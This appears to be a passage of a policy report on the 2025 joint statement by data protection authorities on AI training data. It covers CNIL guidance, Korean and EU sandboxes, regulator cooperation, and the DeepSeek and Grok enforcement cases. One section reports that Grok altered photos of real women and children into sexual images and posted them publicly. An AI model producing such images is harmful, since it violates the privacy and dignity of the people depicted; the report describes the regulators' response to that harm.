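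People must be told if a developer trains a model on their data and the model may memorise it. According to the law firm Hunton, a developer that gets the data indirectly must inform them within a month, or sooner if it contacts them or passes the data on before then. But a developer that scraped millions of web pages cannot practically write to everyone on them. The CNIL allows such a developer, in certain cases, to publish a general notice on its website that lists categories of sources or a few important sources. This is realistic, though few people will look for a notice from a company they have never heard of.

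The recommendation on rights covers people's requests to see, correct or delete their data, or to object to its use. The CNIL separates requests about the training dataset from requests about the model. A dataset is much like any other large database, so a person can ask for a copy of their data, including the labels that annotators attached to it, and have a wrong label corrected. The developer does not have to keep names just to answer such requests, but a person may supply extra details to help it find their record.

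Requests about a model are more difficult. The developer first has to find out whether the model has memorised anything about the person, for example by running a prepared set of prompts. If the model has, and the developer still holds the training data, the developer should consider retraining the model without that person's data. It may refuse if retraining would be disproportionately expensive or technically impossible, but it has to follow technical progress because the refusal may later cease to be justified.

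The CNIL's approach gives developers more certainty than it gives the people whose data they use. Retraining costs the most for the largest models, so the right to deletion is weakest against the systems trained on the most people's data. A developer that has deleted its training data is also better placed to refuse a deletion request than one that has kept it. The CNIL mainly tries to prevent the problem by urging developers to anonymise training data or, failing that, to ensure the finished model is anonymous.

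### Sandboxes

Paragraph 8 also mentions regulatory sandboxes. In South Korea, a company in a sandbox can, under certain conditions, release and test a new AI product while exempt from some or all of the data protection rules, according to Chambers' *Data Protection and Privacy 2025* (2025).

The Korean telephone company KT used a sandbox to develop protection against voice phishing, in which criminals trick people over the phone into handing over money. Asia Business Daily's *Breakthrough in Using Call Data for Developing AI to Prevent Voice Phishing* described the June 2024 arrangement that KT drew on. The financial regulator collects recordings of calls that victims have reported, and the National Forensic Service removes identifying details and passes the recordings to companies. KT trained its first detector, launched in January 2025, on more than 25,000 phishing recordings, Asia Business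 Daily reported. The detector analyses what a caller says and warns the customer if the conversation resembles a scam.

KT then wanted its system to recognise known criminals by their voices. Removing the identifying details would defeat that purpose, and KT could not realistically ask the criminals for consent. It developed the new version in a sandbox project with the PIPC, the science ministry and the forensic service, which spent about ten months refining the voice data. KT launched the service on 30 July 2025, after the PIPC reviewed and approved it, according to Asia Business Daily's *KT Commercializes Real-Time Voice Phishing Detection*. The new version also detects voices altered with AI.

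KT reported that it had analysed 14.6 million calls in the first half of 2025 with 91.6% accuracy, and estimated that it had prevented losses of about 71 billion won. These figures are the company's own and describe the earlier version. A single accuracy rate also combines missed scams with false alarms, which matters because most calls are innocent. Speaker recognition raises a further privacy problem because a system has to analyse the voices of innocent callers to find a criminal's, which is a good reason to test such a service under supervision first.

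The Korean sandbox differs from the PIPC's advance review, in which the regulator checks a planned service for privacy risks and possible violations before launch but does not suspend any rules. KT and its competitor LG Uplus went through such a review for a system that detects phishing numbers (Lee, 2025, *KT, LG Uplus get PIPC approval for AI-powered phishing-detection model*).

The CNIL's sandbox offers less freedom than the Korean one. Colleary described it as thematic, meaning the CNIL picks a field for each round, such as AI in public services in 2023. Its staff then advise the selected projects, but the GDPR still applies in full because a national authority cannot suspend an EU regulation. So a French company could get help with a voice detector like KT's, but the CNIL could not exempt the company from the rules on biometric data.

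The EU's AI Act requires member states to set up another kind of sandbox, specifically for AI, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Balancing Innovation and Oversight*. Article 59 allows participants to reuse lawfully collected personal data for certain projects in the public interest, such as detecting disease, under strict conditions. Hong Kong's privacy commissioner, a signatory since September 2025, opened a sandbox for AI and personal data in July 2026, according to the PCPD's *Privacy Commissioner’s Office and Digital Policy Office Collaborate* (2026). The Global Privacy Assembly, however, left sandboxes out of its 2025 resolutions on AI.

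### Whether advice makes regulators lenient

A regulator that has helped a company design a product may be reluctant to punish the company. Doing so could mean admitting its advice was poor, and its staff may have come to like the people they worked with. The relationship can become friendly. The PIPC gave LG Uplus an award for its phishing detection, according to Asia Business Daily's *LGU+ Receives Personal Information Protection Commission Award*.

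The Irish officials responded to this at the Paris roundtable. Colleary reported that they considered their willingness to talk with companies, clear rules and proportionate penalties all necessary for effective enforcement. Companies still have to document their own assessments before launch, so talking to the regulator does not shift responsibility to it. The officials' view has some merit, because companies have more reason to seek advice early, and to follow it, if they expect the regulator to act against those that don't.

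On 30 July 2026 South Korea's PIPC (2026) announced a fine of 53.979 billion won against KT, its sandbox partner. Hackers had copied the credentials of small base stations that KT installs in homes and businesses to improve reception, and used them to enter its network. They leaked the data of 16,647 subscribers, 368 of whom suffered fraudulent payments. The hackers had access from October 2024 to September 2025, including when KT launched its new phishing detector. The PIPC also decided to accuse KT of obstructing its investigations, partly because KT had deleted server logs, and referred LG Uplus to investigators for tampering with evidence.

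The PIPC was willing to punish companies it had worked with closely, but the fine concerned the security of KT's network, which was unrelated to the phishing detector. A serious fault in a product that the PIPC had itself reviewed and approved would be a harder test of that willingness.

Under the AI Act, authorities may not fine a sandbox participant for breaking the Act if the participant follows the agreed plan and the authorities' guidance in good faith. The same protection covers breaches of data protection law if the data protection authority took part in the sandbox and gave guidance. Participants remain liable for damage to other people. This deliberate leniency is reasonable for a small, closely supervised trial, but it makes the quality of the supervision more important.

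### Cooperation with other regulators

In paragraph 9 the authorities promise to "strengthen" their interactions with other regulators, including those for competition, consumer protection and intellectual property. If regulators don't talk to each other, a company may receive contradictory orders. For example, a competition authority may want a dominant company to share its data with rivals, while a data protection authority usually wants fewer organisations to hold that data.

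The UK has a permanent body for this purpose, the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum. The ICO founded it in 2020 with the Competition and Markets Authority, which also enforces consumer law, and the communications regulator Ofcom. The Financial Conduct Authority joined in 2021. In 2024 the forum opened a pilot advice service, the AI and Digital Hub, which gave companies one coordinated answer to questions that concerned several regulators. A bank planning an AI adviser, for instance, could ask about financial rules and personal data together. The ICO was therefore already practising the cooperation described in paragraph 9 well before it signed the statement.

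In France, the AI Act gives regulators a practical reason to cooperate. The CNIL's joint briefing at Station F was meant partly to explain how the regulators would divide the work. According to the CNIL's *AI system development*, the GDPR and the AI Act both apply when a developer uses personal data to build an AI system, and the CNIL wrote its guidance to be consistent with the Act. For example, its security guidance refers developers to the Act's lists to check whether a planned use is high-risk.

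The CNIL's role under the Act has taken longer to settle. For some high-risk uses, including certain systems for police, border control and courts, the Act directs member states to choose data protection authorities or similarly independent bodies as supervisors. In September 2025, the French government proposed a wider division of tasks, in which the consumer and competition directorate would coordinate and the CNIL would supervise many of the uses that most affect people's rights. The plan needed legislation, and the CNIL still described the role as a future one in its annual report for 2025. The European Commission, not the CNIL, supervises general-purpose models under the Act, and the CNIL's authority over how developers train those models comes from the GDPR.

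Cooperation on intellectual property looks weakest, although the signatories named it. The UK's Intellectual Property Office is not a member of the British forum, and no intellectual property body was among the CNIL's partners at Station F. Copyright and data protection law overlap when developers scrape the web. EU copyright law lets rights holders refuse some automated copying through machine-readable notices, and the CNIL's guidance on legitimate interests gives crawler instructions a similar effect. A common standard for those instructions would help publishers, developers and the people whose data is on the pages.

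## From five signatories to twenty, and the authorities' later joint action

### The signing in Seoul

Fifteen more data protection authorities signed the joint statement in Seoul on 17 September 2025, at a ceremony during the annual meeting of the Global Privacy Assembly (GPA), which the Korean PIPC hosted. According to the CNIL's *Joint Statement on Trustworthy Data Governance for AI* (2025), eleven of them were from the EU: Belgium, Bulgaria, Croatia, Finland, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands, Poland, Spain and Sweden. The other four were from Canada, Hong Kong, Macao and New Zealand. They joined the authorities of Australia, France, Ireland, South Korea and the UK, bringing the total to twenty.

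The European share is large because the CNIL and the Irish DPC invited other authorities through the EDPB, where the EU's regulators already meet. The Polish authority, UODO, described the invitation in *The President of the PL SA signed a statement on data management* (2025). New Zealand's privacy commissioner, Michael Webster, pointed out that most popular AI systems come from outside his country, The Lawyer Mag reported in *NZ, 18 others sign joint statement on trustworthy data governance for AI*. His office alone has little influence over a developer in California, but it has more if nineteen other authorities take the same position.

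New Zealand counted nineteen signatories, one fewer than the CNIL. The CNIL and MLex's *Global AI data protection framework grows signatory numbers to 20* (2025) include the Netherlands, which the lists from The Lawyer Mag and UODO leave out. The shorter lists probably date from before the Dutch authority confirmed its signature, though nobody has explained the difference.

The text that the CNIL and the others signed in Seoul has a new date, but its four paragraphs of reasoning and its commitments on lawful grounds, safety measures and monitoring repeat the Paris text word for word. UODO referred readers to the February copy on the CNIL's website. The fifteen new signatories therefore joined an existing statement without renegotiating it, which made signing easy but also meant that the first five added nothing about what they had done in the seven months since Paris.

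The eleven EU authorities all apply the GDPR, so they added no new general data protection law to the group, but the other four did. New Zealand and Hong Kong, like Australia, do not require organisations to choose from a list of lawful grounds. Canada's federal law for businesses relied mainly on consent at the time, with specific exceptions. The first commitment, to a shared understanding of lawful grounds, therefore became harder to keep as the group grew.

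Four of the ten countries at the Paris roundtable did not sign in either city: Estonia, Japan, Singapore and Slovenia. Japan and the United States are the only G7 countries without a signatory. Fourteen of the EU's 27 member states, including Austria and Denmark, also have none, and no authority from Africa or Latin America signed. The GPA has more than 140 member authorities, so about one in seven had signed.

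The signatories said in Seoul that they hoped more "like-minded" authorities would follow. The CNIL's and the PIPC's accounts of their international meetings in 2026 do not mention any new signatories.

### The Assembly's resolutions of 2025

In the same week, the GPA adopted a much more detailed text on one of the statement's subjects, the *Resolution on the collection, use and disclosure of personal data* (2025), which covers data used to train AI models. Australia's OAIC submitted it, and fifteen authorities co-sponsored it, including the CNIL and the DPC but not the PIPC or the British ICO. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American consumer and privacy law, abstained. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *GPA 2025* (2025), that was the only abstention in the public documents on that year's three resolutions.

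The resolution sets out eight principles: a lawful and fair basis, limits on purpose, data minimisation, transparency, accuracy, security, accountability with privacy by design, and individual rights. Most data protection laws already contain something like them. The resolution is more useful where it applies them to training:

- The fact that data is public does not automatically make it lawful to use. Developers have to consider what people reasonably expect.
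- Developers should consider whether they could train the model without personal data.
- They should have safeguards that prevent and detect attempts to extract personal data from a finished model.
- Where the law provides for it, people should be able to request deletion of their data or object to its use.

The authorities warned that the "indiscriminate" collection and use of personal data for training without a proper legal basis was "imperilling" the right to privacy. They were particularly concerned about the large-scale collection of public data. They also objected to distilling personal data from existing models without a legal basis, and said that economic or political pressure to speed up AI did not excuse developers from following the law.

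The tone of the joint statement is quite different. It discusses flexibility and the need to "secure space for innovation", and it recommends sandboxes, which that year's GPA resolutions omit. It does not mention enforcement, whereas the resolution commits members to coordinate enforcement on generative AI so that developers face "a consistent standard" in training. Ten of the twenty signatories sponsored or co-sponsored the resolution, so a company that read only the joint statement would get too mild an impression of their views.

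The resolution is no more binding than the joint statement, and it complains that data protection authorities have limited resources compared with AI companies. But it gives developers something to check their practices against. It is also the closest thing to the "clear standards" for training data that the signatories had called for in Paris, although its sponsors did not present it that way. The resolution cites the G7 authorities' 2024 Rome statement but not the joint statement. It credits the Rome statement with the view that data protection authorities have a leading part in "shaping data governance", which is nearly the wording of the Paris text.

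A second resolution, submitted by Canada with thirteen co-sponsors, concerned human oversight of decisions that involve AI. The Future of Privacy Forum explained that, under this resolution, oversight can take place throughout the decision process, including in a review afterwards. Oversight is meaningful if the person responsible can actually change the outcome and has a clear role, enough knowledge and resources, and the chance to step in at the right time. Organisations should judge overseers by whether they did the job, not by which decisions they reached. A bank employee who must approve a hundred automated loan refusals an hour would not meet most of these conditions. The third resolution, from an authority in the State of Mexico, dealt with digital education.

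### DeepSeek

In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a chatbot that became one of the world's most downloaded apps within days. It stored users' data in China, and its privacy policy left regulators with many questions. The authorities about to sign the joint statement in Paris responded separately.

The DPC wrote to DeepSeek in late January to ask how it processed the data of people in Ireland. The CNIL announced that it would also question the company. The PIPC, which sent questions on 31 January, went furthest of the five. On its recommendation, DeepSeek suspended new downloads in South Korea on 15 February, four days after the signing. In Australia, the most visible step came from the government, which banned DeepSeek from its own devices on security grounds. The ICO does not appear to have opened a formal investigation.

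Italy's authority, which signed the joint statement only in September, acted faster than any of them. On 28 January it asked DeepSeek for information. The company replied that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it, and two days after the request the authority ordered it to stop processing Italians' data.

European authorities responded separately partly because DeepSeek had no main base in the EU and therefore no lead supervisor there, so each national authority could legally act on its own. In the week of the Paris signing, the EDPB tried to reduce the resulting confusion by expanding its ChatGPT task force to cover AI enforcement in general.

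The PIPC announced on 7 February that it had begun to discuss the case with its British, French and Irish counterparts, but these contacts did not produce a joint letter or a common deadline. The outcomes also differed. In April the PIPC found that DeepSeek had sent Korean users' data, including what they typed into the chatbot, to companies in China and the United States without proper consent or disclosure. DeepSeek made changes, and downloads resumed on 28 April. Two months later Berlin's data protection commissioner asked Apple and Google to remove the app from their German stores because she considered its transfers of data to China unlawful.

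Both decisions may have been right under the law that applied. Korean law allowed DeepSeek to repair much of the problem by informing users and changing its practices, while the GDPR requires companies to ensure that data leaving the EU keeps essentially equivalent protection. Most of these events came before or just after the Paris signing, so they are weak evidence of whether the statement worked, but they provide a baseline for judging later cooperation.

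### Sexual images made with Grok

The authorities faced a bigger case around the turn of 2026, when users of the social network X prompted its AI model, Grok, to alter photographs of real women, and in some cases children, to show them undressed or in sexual poses. Grok posted many of the results publicly. An image of an identifiable person is personal data even if it is fake, so the case fell within the powers of data protection authorities as well as those of the police and online safety regulators.

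Canada's privacy commissioner widened an existing investigation of X in January 2026. The ICO opened formal investigations into X's European company and the developer, xAI, on 3 February, and the DPC announced its own inquiry on 17 February. X has its European base in Dublin, so the DPC leads for the whole EU, including France, where criminal prosecutors searched X's offices. The British and Irish authorities investigated the same conduct in parallel under nearly identical laws.

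The authorities could have gone further by investigating jointly, as the ICO and the Canadian commissioner did after a data breach at the genetic testing company 23andMe. That investigation ended in June 2025. Joint investigations let authorities share evidence and staff, and the company has to answer most questions only once. But they are slow to set up, and each authority still has to reach its own decision under its own law.

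On 23 February, 61 authorities published the *Joint Statement on AI-Generated Imagery and the Protection of Privacy* (2026), which the GPA's working group on enforcement coordinated. They wrote that organisations should build strong safeguards against non-consensual intimate images, be open about what their systems can do, remove harmful content quickly on request and give children extra protection. They did not name Grok or X, but referred to image generators "integrated into widely accessible social media platforms", which most readers would have taken to mean Grok.

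The CNIL, the DPC, the PIPC and the ICO, four of the first five signatories of the Paris statement, also signed this one. The fifth, the OAIC, did not, and the only Australian signatory was the information commissioner's office of the state of Queensland. The OAIC may have left the matter to Australia's eSafety Commissioner, a separate regulator with specific powers over intimate images, but it has not given this as its reason. Fourteen of the Paris statement's twenty signatories signed individually. The other six were the authorities of Australia, Macao, Finland, Luxembourg, Spain and Sweden, though the last four belong to the EDPB, which signed as a body.

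The 61 authorities wrote that they were acting "to encourage the development of innovative and privacy-protective AI", which repeats the end of the Paris statement's title almost exactly. They did not cite that statement, so the wording is at most weak evidence of a link. But the phrase is out of place in a text about sexual abuse, and someone involved in the drafting probably had the earlier document at hand.

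Cooperation was better organised than in the DeepSeek case. The authorities published a common position within about two months of the first reports, and it reached many countries that had no investigation of their own. Singapore, Slovenia, Brazil, Kenya and Nigeria signed it, though none had joined the Paris statement. A small authority could cite the text when it wrote to a company.

The promise to work together was still modest. The authorities "aim to share information" about their approaches, as far as their laws allow, and set no timetable. The GPA's network, which is older and much larger than the group of twenty, did the organising, so the joint statement probably deserves little credit for this improvement.

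### The meetings of 2026

The CNIL was host again on 25 and 26 June 2026, when the G7's data protection authorities met in Paris. The ICO attended as a member and the PIPC as a guest, so three of the first five signatories were present. According to the CNIL's *Emerging technologies and the protection of children* (2026), the authorities adopted a statement on checking users' ages without undermining their privacy, and a paper on connected home devices used by children. The ICO led the work on the paper. The CNIL presented a summary of how different authorities approach smart glasses, which can film people without their knowledge.

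The agenda also included AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks such as booking travel or sending email with little supervision. In their communiqué, the G7 Data Protection and Privacy Authorities (2026) listed the agents' autonomy, complicated supply chains, automated decisions and reduced human intervention as possible problems, but agreed only to keep sharing information. They also welcomed a Japanese enforcement project to collect the G7 authorities' public cases in one repository, which could let an authority planning a case quickly see how others had handled a similar one. The authorities did not refer to the joint statement.

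On 30 June, the PIPC held the first event it had organised from scratch as co-chair of the GPA's working group on AI, a webinar where it presented its risk procedure and its guidelines on generative AI. It also invited the enforcement working group, and planned a second webinar, on investigations, for later in the year. The ICO was the only other original signatory to give a presentation. The PIPC's subjects closely matched the Paris commitments on safety measures and legal certainty, but its announcement does not mention the joint statement either.

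The Global Privacy Assembly (GPA) held its next annual meeting in Brussels from 16 to 19 November 2026, alongside an IAPP congress, as it had announced. Members adopted resolutions on AI agents, privacy-enhancing technologies (tools for using data while exposing less of it), AI in education, money laundering and exchanging good practice, according to the CNIL's *AI and Education*. By then, age checks, deepfakes and agents had become more prominent in the authorities' joint work than the legal grounds for training AI, the first subject of the Paris statement.

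According to the CNIL, which chairs the working group on digital education, the education resolution has eleven principles, beginning with the best interests of the child. Others cover who is responsible for what, a legal basis with strict limits on purpose, risk assessments, automated decisions and contracts with suppliers. The last two matter because schools usually buy their software and have little chance of examining how it works. For example, before signing a contract for an AI tutor, a school would have to settle whether the supplier may reuse pupils' answers for training.

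In six accompanying commitments, the authorities promised to raise awareness, write further guidelines, promote the resolution, work with children's rights groups and international organisations, and share resources. They also agreed to emphasise the need for a legal framework on AI in schools. This demand is firmer than anything in the joint statement, which contains no request for new legislation. The CNIL's account of Brussels does not mention the joint statement.

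*개보위, 글로벌 프라이버시 리더십 발휘* (방, 2026), published before the meeting, reported that the chair of Korea's PIPC, Kyung Hee Song, would also meet Ireland's DPC there, along with the Japanese, Dutch and Brazilian authorities and representatives of Google and Meta. The PIPC had planned a session on data protection authorities in the AI era, where it would propose ways to help newer regulators. *ODPA at Global Privacy Assembly* (Guernsey Press, 2026) described a panel on that theme, led by Guernsey's authority, with speakers from Brazil, East Africa and Korea.

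National authorities continued to deal with individual companies. On 4 December 2026, Ireland's Data Protection Commission said in its *DPC statement on AI agents, other personalised intelligence tools* (2026) that it had been in contact in recent weeks with several global technology companies about AI agents and the training of the models behind them. It was acting as the companies' lead supervisor in the EU, a role the GDPR gives it independently of the joint statement.
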